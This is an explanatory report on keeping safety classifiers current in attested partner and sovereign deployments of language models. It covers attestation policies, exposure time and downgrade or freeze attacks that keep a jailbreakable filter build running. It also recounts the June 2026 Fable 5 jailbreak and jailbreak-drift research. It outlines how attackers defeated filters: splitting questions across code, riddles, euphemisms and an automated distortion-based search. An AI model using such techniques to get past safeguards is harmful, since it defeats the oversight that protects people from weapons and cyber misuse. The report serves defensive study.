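# Keeping safety classifiers up to date on attested partner and sovereign AI deployments

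## What a safety classifier is, what attestation checks, and why updates break the match

A safety classifier is a smaller AI system that works alongside a large language model. It checks users' requests or the model's answers, and blocks or reroutes those it flags as dangerous. Developers add classifiers because people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. When a jailbreak also gets past the classifier, the developer trains a better classifier to replace it.

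A developer can make that swap whenever it chooses on its own servers, but it may also supply models that run on other organizations' machines. In a partner deployment, another company serves the model on its infrastructure. In a sovereign deployment, the infrastructure belongs to a state or to an operator that the state trusts. The developer cannot inspect those machines directly, so it needs another way to know that the classifier is running at all. One way is remote attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed report of the software it loaded and a distant party checks the report. The simplest check accepts only one exact build of the software, so it rejects any other build, whether the classifier has been repaired or sabotaged.

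### What goes into a classifier, and what an update can change

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the system that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, built to guard Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It works in two stages. A linear probe, which is a very small classifier, takes as its input the numbers that Claude computes internally while writing an answer, and scores every exchange as it unfolds. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes on to a second classifier, itself a language model, which reads the question and the answer together. The final score is a weighted sum of the two:

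z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

In a month-long trial on live traffic, the probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation.

An update can change any part of this, most obviously the weights, the learned numbers inside the probe and the second classifier. These change whenever the developer retrains on new examples. The examples come from a "constitution", a written set of rules for which content is allowed. The developer edits the rules, generates synthetic conversations from them and trains on the result, so an edited rule reaches a running machine as a change in weights. Willison (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, quotes a passage from Anthropic's original paper that presents editing the rules as a selling point, since it lets the developer adapt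 quickly to new threats.

Thresholds are simpler and may be a single number in a settings file. Lowering the threshold makes the classifier catch more attacks but also refuse more harmless questions. In several experiments, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the classifier refused 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations.

The enforcement code can matter as much as the classifier's training. It determines what text the classifier receives, when to escalate, how to average the scores over successive words and when to cut an answer off. Anthropic's older system had one filter for requests and another for answers. When Cunningham and colleagues had their standard request filter check answers in context too, with no special training for this, the rate at which hired attackers found serious vulnerabilities fell by about half, from 13 in 695,000 attempts to 2 in 226,000. The counts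 are small and the two systems guarded different Claude models, so the exact ratio deserves little weight.

The probe complicates running the model elsewhere. It reads the internal numbers of one particular model, so a new version of that model presumably needs a new probe. For the same reason, the probe has to run where the model runs, so a partner cannot call it as a separate service.

A safeguard build is one numbered release of the classifier with its weights, its thresholds and the code that enforces its verdicts. To illustrate a general problem, suppose that a developer's current release is build 41 and someone has found a jailbreak that defeats it. Build 42 fixes the fault, but a partner cloud and a ministry with its own data centre are both running build 41.

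### The parties

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs, starts with three parties: the owner of the model, the owner of the input data, and the service provider whose computers run the model. The design assumes that each party treats the others as possible attackers. Attestation adds a hardware maker and a verifier. The standard terms for their roles come from *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, a document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards.

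| Party | What it does | Usual role in the vocabulary of Birkholz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Owns the model, issues safeguard builds, states which measurements are good | Reference value provider; also relying party when it holds the model's key |
| Cloud or data-centre operator | Owns and runs the machines | Runs the attester, the machine that must prove itself |
| Customer | Sends requests and receives answers | Relying party, if it checks the result before sending data |
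| Hardware maker | Builds the chip and vouches for the keys inside it | Endorser |
| Verifier | Checks each report against an appraisal policy | Verifier |

One company can hold several of these roles, which affects who has to trust whom. On Nitro Enclaves, the protected environments that Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out, AWS runs the machines and also signs the reports. If the model's key is also stored in AWS's key service, AWS could technically bypass the policy that protects the key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out this risk for any key service run by a provider.

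The vocabulary also distinguishes the verifier, a program that applies the appraisal policy, from the verifier's owner, the person or body with authority to write that policy. The owner therefore decides whether build 42 may start at the ministry and whether build 41 may keep running.

### Attestation step by step

Attestation depends on a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor whose memory the machine's owner and operator cannot read. The model arrives at the partner's or ministry's site encrypted, and only software inside such an environment can obtain the key.

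1. The developer packs the operating system, the serving program and the safeguard build into one image. The build tool computes a measurement of it, a cryptographic hash that serves as a fingerprint. As AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* explains, the Nitro tool prints separate hashes for the whole image, for the kernel and boot code, and for the application. The developer passes these on as reference values, the measurements that the verifier will accept.
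2. The operator starts the image in a trusted execution environment. The platform hashes what it has actually loaded, without relying on the operator's word for it.
3. The software inside asks the platform for an attestation report. The report contains the measurement and a public key newly made inside the environment. It can also contain a nonce, a random number from the verifier that stops anyone from replaying an old report. The platform signs the report with a key that the software cannot reach.
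4. The verifier checks that the signature traces back to the platform's published certificate, that the nonce is right, and that the measurement satisfies the appraisal policy.
5. If everything passes, the key service encrypts the model's decryption key with the public key from the report and sends it back. Only the environment that made the public key can open the reply. It decrypts the model and starts to answer requests. This last step is key release.

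*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents an attestation system for AI agents, built on Nitro Enclaves, that lets a user ask for proof that a stated filter ran before a given answer. Producing a report took about a tenth of a second and checking it took about five milliseconds, so the cryptography is not what makes safeguard updates slow.

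In the five-step sequence, the check happens when the software starts and asks for its key. Afterwards the model stays decrypted in protected memory, and nothing in the sequence takes the key back. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a machine's state, or the policy itself, may change right after a report is sent. A machine at the ministry that passed the check on Monday can therefore still be serving on Friday, even if the policy has since changed and would no longer let it start.

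### Why build 42 fails the check

NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US government's specification for the hashes that most attestation systems use, states that any change to the input will almost certainly change the output, and that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Jin and colleagues altered one line of a safety filter's code in ten trials, and the measurement stopped matching in all ten.

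This is ideal for catching sabotage but awkward for repairs. Suppose build 42 differed from build 41 only in a threshold lowered from 0.5 to 0.4, a one-byte change in a settings file. The hash of the image would be completely different. A policy that requires build 41's hash would reject build 42 and continue releasing the model's key to any machine that starts build 41, which is still vulnerable to the jailbreak.

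AWS, for example, lets a customer write the expected image hash into the policy on an encryption key, and the key service then decrypts only for an environment whose attested hash is identical. For whole virtual machines, AWS similarly advises customers in its European Sovereign Cloud documentation to allow access only when the measurements match those they generated with the image.

The deeper trouble is that hashes have no order. Given two of them, a verifier cannot work out which build is newer or which is safer, and somebody has to supply that knowledge from outside. Equality is only one of the tests open to a policy, however. Birkholz and colleagues also list membership in a set of approved values and a range between two values, and cloud providers add a test of who signed the image. The choice matters a good deal for builds 41 and 42:

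| Appraisal policy | Build 41 (known jailbreak) | Build 42 (repaired) | Tampered, unsigned build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash equals that of 41 | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Hash is that of 41 or 42 | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Developer's key signed it | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Hash equals that of 42 | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Developer's key signed it, version 42 or later | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

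Google argues for the signature test in a tutorial for Confidential Space, its service for running attested software. The owner of the protected data would have to edit a hash-based policy for every new image, but with signatures can name a trusted signing key once and have an auditor sign each image that passes inspection. AWS offers an equivalent measurement of the signing certificate, which stays the same when the image changes.

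Google's tutorial says that switching from a list of hashes to a signature rule brings no loss of security, because the same parties remain trusted. That is fair for admitting new builds, but the switch makes old builds harder to retire. With a list of hashes, the owner can retire a build by deleting its entry. The tutorial's signature policy has no entry for each build and no condition on the version of the signed image, so a build that the auditor signed last year still passes. Some systems therefore add a security version number, which the developer raises when a release fixes a security fault.

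A developer could also avoid the mismatch by keeping the classifier out of the measured image. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a similar design for the main model, in which the protected program is a generic loader that fetches encrypted weights, so it can serve many models and seldom needs to change. If classifier weights were loaded the same way, build 42 could be installed without changing any hash, but so could a classifier that blocks nothing, unless the measured loader checked what it fetched. The experiment by Jin and colleagues had a similar gap. They measured the code that calls the content filter, but the filter itself, Llama Guard 3, ran on an outside service that the user had to trust.

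Some platforms also hash the security policy. Microsoft's *Attestation in Confidential containers on Azure Container Instances* explains that the hardware report includes a hash of the policy that the virtual machine enforces, and that nobody can change this policy while the machine is running. Changing it requires starting a new machine, which must then attest again.

### What attestation cannot show

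None of the five steps tests whether the filter works. In their demonstration, Jin and colleagues found that the content filter had a recall of 0.54 on unsafe messages, meaning that it missed nearly half of them. About four in ten of its alarms were false. The proofs that the filter had run were still valid. Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should read or advertise such a proof as "proof of safety".

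Build 41 is in the same position. After the jailbreak becomes known, the partner's machines keep correctly reporting that build 41 is running, but those reports provide no more assurance of safety than build 41 itself does. The nonce does not help, because it shows only that the report is recent, not whether the build is up to date.

A matching hash also doesn't show what the software does, so someone has to examine the build before its hash goes on the approved list. For ordinary code, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the parties audit the source and then each compile it to confirm that they all get the same image. This method could confirm where a classifier's weights came from only if the training could be repeated exactly, and the ministry would learn very little from reading millions of learned numbers. It would have to test the classifier itself or accept the developer's tests.

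The measured program may also have security flaws. Jin and colleagues' design measures the filter's wrapper but not the agent inside it, so an agent that could run arbitrary commands might bypass the filter while the measurement stayed correct.

### Exposure time

Since attestation vouches equally for a good filter and a broken one, the protection that users of the partner cloud and the ministry actually get depends on how quickly build 42 takes over. Exposure time is the time from the discovery of a jailbreak until the last vulnerable build stops serving requests. When the stages follow one another, it is their sum:

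exposure time = finding + retraining + testing + signing + approval + rollout + retirement

The total time is measured from when anyone first discovers the jailbreak, even an attacker who keeps it secret. The finding stage lasts until the developer knows about the jailbreak and can reproduce it. The developer does the retraining, testing and signing once. Approval, the decision to add build 42 to the appraisal policy, happens separately at each site, as do the rollout to the machines and the retirement of build 41. The total time therefore depends on the slowest site.

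Some invented numbers, in days, show how this plays out:

| Stage | Partner cloud | Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | 2 | 2 |
| Retraining | 3 | 3 |
| Testing | 2 | 2 |
| Signing | 1 | 1 |
| Approval | 1 | 14 |
| Rollout | 2 | 3 |
| Retirement of build 41 | 1 | 5 |
| **Total** | **12** | **30** |

In this example, the exposure time is 30 days. Training the classifiers twice as fast would shorten it by a day and a half, while halving the ministry's approval time would shorten it by a week. The proportions will differ in real deployments, and how much exposure is acceptable depends partly on how quickly filters have gone out of date in the past.

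Retiring the old build is the easiest step to forget, because by then build 42 is running and the problem looks solved. To avoid an outage, an operator will normally approve build 42 alongside build 41, move the machines over, and only then remove build 41 from the policy. Until then, anyone who can start a machine can start build 41 and receive the model's key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe this danger for protected software in general under the name "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave": an attacker runs a retired program with a known flaw, which still has decryption rights because nobody updated the policy. They are concerned with theft of the model's weights. In the case of a safety classifier, the attacker would get a working copy of the model behind a filter they already know how to beat.

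The developer can also shorten the exposure by withdrawing approval of build 41 and shutting down the machines that still run it before build 42 is ready. The partner and the ministry then have no model until build 42 arrives. Contracts and authority determine whether a ministry would accept that and whether the developer would have the right to impose it.

### Downgrade and freeze attacks

Slow work alone can cause the delays above. An attacker, or an operator who finds the new filter a nuisance, can also prolong exposure on purpose. The Update Framework's *Security* lists the ways to delay updates like this, and was written for a widely used system that protects software updates.

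In a downgrade attack, which The Update Framework calls a rollback attack, an attacker makes a system run an older, validly signed build with known weaknesses. For example, after a partner cloud moves to build 42, an intruder could reinstall build 41, whose signature is still valid.

In a freeze attack, an attacker hides a newer build so that the old one keeps running. The ministry's machines check for updates every night, and each time a tampered server reports that build 41 is the latest.

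## The Fable 5 jailbreak of June 2026: how fast a filter goes out of date

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had the strongest safeguards Anthropic had ever applied, including safety classifiers for cybersecurity, and Mythos 5 had fewer. On June 12, the US government restricted both models after learning of a jailbreak of Fable 5, and Anthropic took them offline for everyone. Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier.

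Anthropic and its cloud partners run Fable 5 as a central service, and none of the published accounts mentions attestation. The episode shows how urgent a filter update can become, but not how an attested deployment would have handled one.

### From release to shutdown

Three partner clouds had Fable 5 from the first day. AWS offered it in Virginia and Stockholm through Amazon Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Claude Fable 5*, announced it for Google Cloud, and Microsoft (2026) added it to Foundry. When a request on AWS looked harmful, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

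Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On Friday, June 12, after learning of their report, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals inside or outside the United States from both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users.

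*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that the Commerce Department acted when Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. The government had never before used these powers to restrict an AI model.

The partner clouds followed within hours. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a page on an outage-tracking site, preserves a notice that AWS posted at 01:26 UTC on June 13 (Friday evening in the United States). Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions. A government that depends on a foreign model might therefore want a copy that nobody abroad can switch off.

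If Amazon's researchers found the technique after the release, the exposure time was a little over three days at most. The exposure ended with a shutdown because no better filter existed yet, and users then went almost three weeks without the model.

### The new classifier and the return

Anthropic worked with the government to train a classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic published no figure for that increase. The 99% figure covers only the reported technique. The block rate for reworded versions would better indicate how long the repair will last, but the announcement doesn't include it.

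The government lifted its restrictions in stages. On June 26 it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations, which *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts at more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on June 30 in a letter to Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown, according to *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (Info-Tech Research Group, 2026). Those 18 days included training, testing and negotiation, so we can't tell from them how long the classifier alone took.

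Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on July 1. For AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic promised access "as quickly as possible". AWS restored access quickly. Classmethod, a Japanese reseller of Anthropic's models, reports in *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) that it got an answer from Fable 5 at 15:50 Japan time on July 1, or 23:50 on June 30 in California. Bedrock listed the model in five regions, up from two, but a worldwide routing option returned errors, and a second access point returned a message that the model did not exist.

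The dates for the other two clouds are less clear. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), a log of release notes, records that Claude Sonnet 5 arrived on June 30 and Claude Opus 5 on July 24, but its entries from June 29 to August 15 don't mention Fable 5's return. Anthropic's announcement gives no date for Foundry.

Classmethod tested Bedrock by sending a greeting. The reply showed that the model was running but not which classifier was in use, so the tester relied on Anthropic's announcement for that. On an attested service, a customer could have compared the measurement of the running build with the reference value for the new build.

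### How serious the jailbreak was

Anthropic argues that the jailbreak was minor. The company gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested, even the small, older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit demonstration.

The argument also depends on how Anthropic sets its filters. The classifiers let a request through only if it looks very clearly safe, so they deliberately block many that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these blocked but low-risk requests the safety margin, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak gets a request in this margin past the classifiers. A narrow harmful jailbreak draws out a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one draws out a whole class of dangerous behaviours.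 Anthropic classes every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 as minor.

Officials took the finding more seriously. According to CNAS, the administration described a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic at first described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" backed only by "verbal evidence". Bove reports that the administration feared hostile actors could get around the model's guardrails. Testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

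On June 26, CNAS wrote that the severity was still contested and blamed the lack of any standing process for assessing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, call the finding an "alleged narrow cyber jailbreak". But they also warn that developers in general have reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand testing.

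Anthropic's comparison with other models is the most concrete evidence on either side. If Haiku 4.5 can write the same exploit, an attacker gained little from getting it out of Fable 5. But Anthropic was testing its own product, and the comparison covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. The public has to rely mostly on Anthropic's account of what else the technique might have gotten out of the model.

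### How a filter ages

Amazon's researchers were deliberately testing Fable 5, but a filter also becomes less effective when nobody is targeting it specifically, because the jailbreaks in circulation keep changing. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) measured this drift with 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 ordinary requests dated from February to December 2023.

About 3,000 of the jailbreaks came from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which prompts worked. The researchers drew ten for each day. Half the time they favoured prompts with many votes, to imitate novices, and half the time prompts whose votes were rising fast, to imitate experienced users. They took another 900 from online forums and other prompt-sharing sites and checked them by hand. The ordinary requests came from the logs of a public chatbot.

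They then trained a small language model to detect jailbreaks, using only the first month of data, and left it unchanged. With its threshold set to wrongly flag 0.1% of ordinary requests, the detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at the start and 5.5% nine months later.

With weekly retraining, the detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks across the test period, compared with 4.2% for the detector that stayed fixed. Each week, the researchers used the current detector to label that week's prompts as harmless or not, added these labels to the training data, and trained a new detector. Perfect labels also gave 0.3%, so paying people to label every prompt would not have helped. In the last month of data, a detector retrained monthly did as well as one retrained weekly.

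That result depended on a good start. When the researchers had only one week of human-labelled data to begin with, the detector's own labels were less reliable and the schedule mattered more. A detector that they never retrained missed 4.5% of jailbreaks in this setting, with false alarms at 0.3%:

| Retraining interval | Missed, using the detector's own labels | Missed, using human labels |
|---|---|---|
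| Weekly | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Monthly | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| Every two months | 4.5% | 0.4% |

Self-labelling works because each week's jailbreaks mostly resemble the previous week's, but it fails when an entirely new kind of attack appears. Piet and colleagues tested two kinds of machine-generated attack that were absent from their data, and the regularly retrained detector caught only 14% and 10% of the successful ones.

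A second method, called active monitoring, caught 79% and 51%. It takes a suspicious prompt, replaces the harmful question inside it with ten other harmful questions, and checks whether a model answers them, so the jailbreak's wording matters much less than its effect. Active monitoring wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary requests, so the researchers suggest using it to alert human analysts, who could add new attacks to the detector's training set.

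The attackers in this study were also fairly easy to defend against. They wrote their prompts by hand, put everything in a single message and did not know that a detector existed. Skilled attackers are much faster. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. For Fable 5, the institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agentic tasks within days.

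The institute had published a method for such attacks in February. The attacker starts with harmful prompts and adds random distortions until some of the prompts get past the filter. The attacker then improves the jailbreak text, using the share of prompts that get through as a score, and gradually removes the distortions until the undistorted prompts get through too. This requires only the model's responses, not access to its internals.

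If today's jailbreaks change about as slowly as those of 2023, a ministry that takes 30 days to install each new build would therefore lose little protection to ordinary drift. But it would be exposed for the whole 30 days to a jailbreak that a skilled team designed for its current build.

Retraining also needs data, which is harder to get from other people's machines. Weekly self-labelling uses every prompt that users sent that week. At launch, AWS told Bedrock customers that Anthropic required it to keep Fable 5's inputs and outputs for 30 days, with human review. AWS also said that this data would leave its security boundary. The data was kept to detect patterns of misuse that can't be seen in a single exchange.

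The successor model, Fable 5.1, has data retention and safety review rules wherever Anthropic's partners offer it, but AWS (2026) describes a new arrangement that will let eligible customers keep the data in a cloud environment they control. A ministry that shares none of its prompts would have to detect some jailbreaks itself or rely on others to find them elsewhere.

### What changed from one filter to the next

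More training data was only part of how Anthropic improved its filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues compared four successive designs, and hired attackers to find serious vulnerabilities in each:

| Design | Serious vulnerabilities found | Computing cost relative to the first | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filters for requests and answers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 100% | 0.073% |
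| One filter reading both together | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| A cheap filter passing suspicious cases to a better one | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| A probe passing suspicious cases to a better filter | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Attackers had beaten the first design in two main ways. They scattered a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program and told the model to reassemble it, so that each piece looked harmless to the request filter. They also had the model answer in riddles or call chemicals "food flavorings", which the answer filter could not decode because it checked answers without the questions. Both tricks can make the model less capable. On a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and 49% under another. The difference worried Cunningham and colleagues because it suggested that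 attackers could find versions that reduced the model's capabilities less.

The repair let the existing request filter read the answers as well, which required changing the code around it. A partner deployment that accepts new classifier weights but keeps the surrounding code fixed could not have received it.

It was also expensive, so the next two designs mostly cut costs. The two-stage design held up as well as the single filter against the hired attackers, but experts outside that program still found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In over 1,700 hours of attacks on the final design, nobody found a universal jailbreak, and the one serious vulnerability took 30 hours to find. The drop in cost is much larger and more certain than the final design's improvement in security over the previous two, which is based on very few discoveries and could partly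 be luck.

The final design has a drawback for anyone who updates the model and its filter separately. The probe calculates its score for each word, or piece of a word, as

z = W · ψ + b

Here ψ is a long list of numbers the guarded model has just computed internally, W is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a constant. Cunningham and colleagues got the best results when ψ included numbers from every layer of the model. When a developer retrains the model, the number at a given position may come to represent something else, in which case the old weight for that position no longer fits. If the new model has more layers, ψ and W no longer have the same length.

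The second-stage classifier reads ordinary text, so it can move between models more easily than the probe can. If the partner cloud upgrades its model but keeps the probe from build 42, each component could have an approved hash even though the combination protects badly. An appraisal policy would therefore need to approve the model and the safeguard build as a pair.

### A newer filter can be looser

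Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, because Anthropic could not yet reliably tell which ones were dangerous. Users who asked about their lab results often got an answer from a weaker model. The alternative to this broad block was to delay the whole release by weeks or months.

On August 7, Anthropic announced a replacement classifier that reduced these fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and professional research with possible weapons uses. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked. The announcement gives no figures for how many dangerous requests either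 classifier misses.

Anthropic's new cybersecurity filter in June blocked more than the old one, but its new biology filter in August blocked much less. A higher build number therefore doesn't guarantee a stricter filter, which is a problem for any minimum-version rule. Updates also differ in urgency. A site that kept the old biology classifier through August would have annoyed its users without exposing anyone to a known jailbreak, whereas a site that kept the cybersecurity classifier replaced in June would have remained open to the technique in Amazon's report.

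### Keeping earlier repairs

Each retraining can also undo an earlier repair, because all the repairs share the same weights and training on new examples shifts them. Build 43 might stop a new jailbreak but let through one that build 42 had stopped.

Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out how much depends on this. They consider a fixed set of N possible attacks and repeated rounds of testing and repair, and make three assumptions. In each round, testing has at least a probability ε of finding any given attack that still works. Developers repair whatever testing finds before the next round. And no update loses earlier protection: if D_t is the set of attacks that the defence stops in round t, then D_t is contained in D_{t+1}. The probability that any attack still works after t rounds is then at most

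N × (1 − ε)^t

With 100 attacks and a 10% chance of finding each one per round, the probability drops below 5% after 73 rounds. Without the third assumption, the guarantee no longer holds, because the developer could keep repairing the same few jailbreaks forever.

To save computing time, Piet and colleagues retrained their detector each week on only the half of the data it was least certain about. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it missed 2.2% of jailbreaks, compared with 0.2% when they retrained it on all the data and 2.0% when they never retrained it. They concluded that training on the full data is important to keep the detector's own mistakes from corrupting it.

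Fable 5's June classifier stops Amazon's technique partly by flagging more ordinary coding requests, and Anthropic has promised to reduce those false alarms. Every later build that relaxes the filter could make the technique work again. The obvious precaution is to run every known jailbreak against each candidate build before signing it. Majumdar and Chavan point out that keeping a test in a database protects nobody if the current defence has started to fail it. To repeat the check, a partner or ministry would need the developer's collection of working jailbreaks, which the developer has good reason to guard.

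Reinstalling an old build also breaks the third assumption. An operator who goes back from build 42 to build 41 loses all the repairs made in between, however carefully the developer preserved them during training.

Even with perfect retention, the filter may never be finished. Majumdar and Chavan also consider a set of attacks that keeps growing, for example because newer models accept longer conversations. Each attack eventually gets a repair, but another may still work at any given time. In their numerical experiments, faster repair could shorten a compromise without making one less likely.

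### How urgent an update is, and who decides

In July 2026, after restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It runs from CJS-0, for findings of informational value only, to CJS-4, for critical ones, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points and add up the scores:

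- **Capability gain:** how far it takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

Assessors may raise the level above the one set by the sum, for instance if no repair is possible in the near term, but they may not lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the scoring ends at CJS-0. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it in December 2021 would have been severe, but the same output would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

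Anthropic's draft sets a fixed response only for jailbreaks in the most severe class, such as one that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks. For those, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it has confirmed the severity. A contract for a partner or sovereign deployment could add its own deadline for every level. At CJS-4, the key service might refuse the old build immediately, even if the replacement isn't ready. At CJS-1, the ministry could wait for the next scheduled release.

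Getting everyone to accept the score is difficult. If Anthropic's tests are right that weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the June jailbreak would have a capability gain of zero and score CJS-0. Yet the government considered the same finding serious enough for an export control order. Action would have been due that day if the deadline were based on the government's judgment, but none would have been required in June if it were based on the developer's score.

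CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency do the assessment, reproducing each reported jailbreak and testing it on models from across the industry. Three of CNAS's four proposed criteria overlap with Anthropic's: how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous its results are and how many people can obtain it. The fourth, which the CJS scale does not score separately, is whether the jailbreak keeps working through a long conversation or a long agentic task.

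Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers currently control both the severity rating and the repair schedule. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests unreleased models for many developers. Even with those contacts, Gleave finds that developers dispute severity, decide on their own when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee that they will act at all. Barton-Cooper once sent the developer SpaceXAI a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Both work in this field and would benefit if developers treated outside testers better, but their complaint about deadlines is consistent with Anthropic's published draft scale, which contains no time limits.

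Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the scale and want an independent clearinghouse to apply something like it. The clearinghouse would receive jailbreak reports, grade them, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish how long each model took to fix. Google has argued against disclosure programs for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic finished its June repair within 18 days, which supports their argument, but only for a single technique.

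The clearinghouse proposal would leave out organizations that run a developer's model on their own machines, unless the clearinghouse counted them as affected parties. If it didn't, a ministry still running build 41 might hear about the jailbreak only when the developer chose to tell it. Under the confidentiality terms of Anthropic's bounty program for weapons-related jailbreaks, a researcher may not tell outsiders about a finding without the company's consent, even after a repair. Under the newer program for Fable 5's cybersecurity jailbreaks, anyone can report without signing such terms and may publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. The published repair times would also look too short if they counted only the time until the developer updated its own servers, while the ministry's machines were still waiting for build 42.

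## NVIDIA's design for models on customer hardware: approving each build by its exact hash

How long a ministry waits for build 42 depends partly on how software gets approved to receive the model's key. The chip maker NVIDIA has published a design, last updated in June 2026, that lets an AI developer install a proprietary model on a customer's hardware while keeping the weights secret. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction*, customers can also keep sensitive data on machines they control, rely less on per-use charges and predict their costs better. In this design, approval is tied to the software's exact measurements, so every new build needs its own approval.

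In the main version, the model runs inside a virtual machine. NVIDIA also has a version for Kubernetes, a system that runs packaged software across many computers. The container software for this version became generally available in May 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations*.

Neither version was written with safety classifiers in mind. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* lists what the virtual machine's image contains, from the inference server to the attestation client, and ends with "nothing else"; the list doesn't include a classifier. But NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires anything that can access readable prompts or responses to run inside the attested environment. A safety classifier reads both, so its builds would presumably go through the same approvals as the surrounding software.

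### Who controls what

The developer builds the guest image, which is all the software the virtual machine boots. The measurements cover the boot loader, the operating system kernel, the drivers, the inference server and any setting that affects policy. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* also calls for evidence about the firmware, the processor and the graphics chip.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides control among several parties. The last column applies that division to build 42:

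| Party | Controls | Power over build 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Guest image, encrypted weights, key-release policy | Builds it and defines which measurements are good |
| Key-release authority | Reference values, verifier's policy, key service | Has to register it before it can receive the key |
| Platform operator | Physical machines, firmware, launching of virtual machines | Can refuse to start it |
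| Supplier of the attestation software | Measuring tools and attestation client | Can delay it if the tools fail |
| Customer | Which data goes in, who may use the service, what it logs | Can stop sending requests |

In the Kubernetes version, NVIDIA assigns the guest image to the attestation software's supplier, and the developer controls only the package that runs inside it. The supplier and the platform operator register the reference values, so either could delay build 42 even if it had no objection to the build's contents.

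The design keeps the operator from reading the weights, but NVIDIA still trusts the operator for availability. The operator can switch a machine off, block its network or refuse to launch it. With ordinary software, the customer then loses service, but an operator who refuses to launch a filter update such as build 42 can keep build 41 running, which leaves the jailbreak open.

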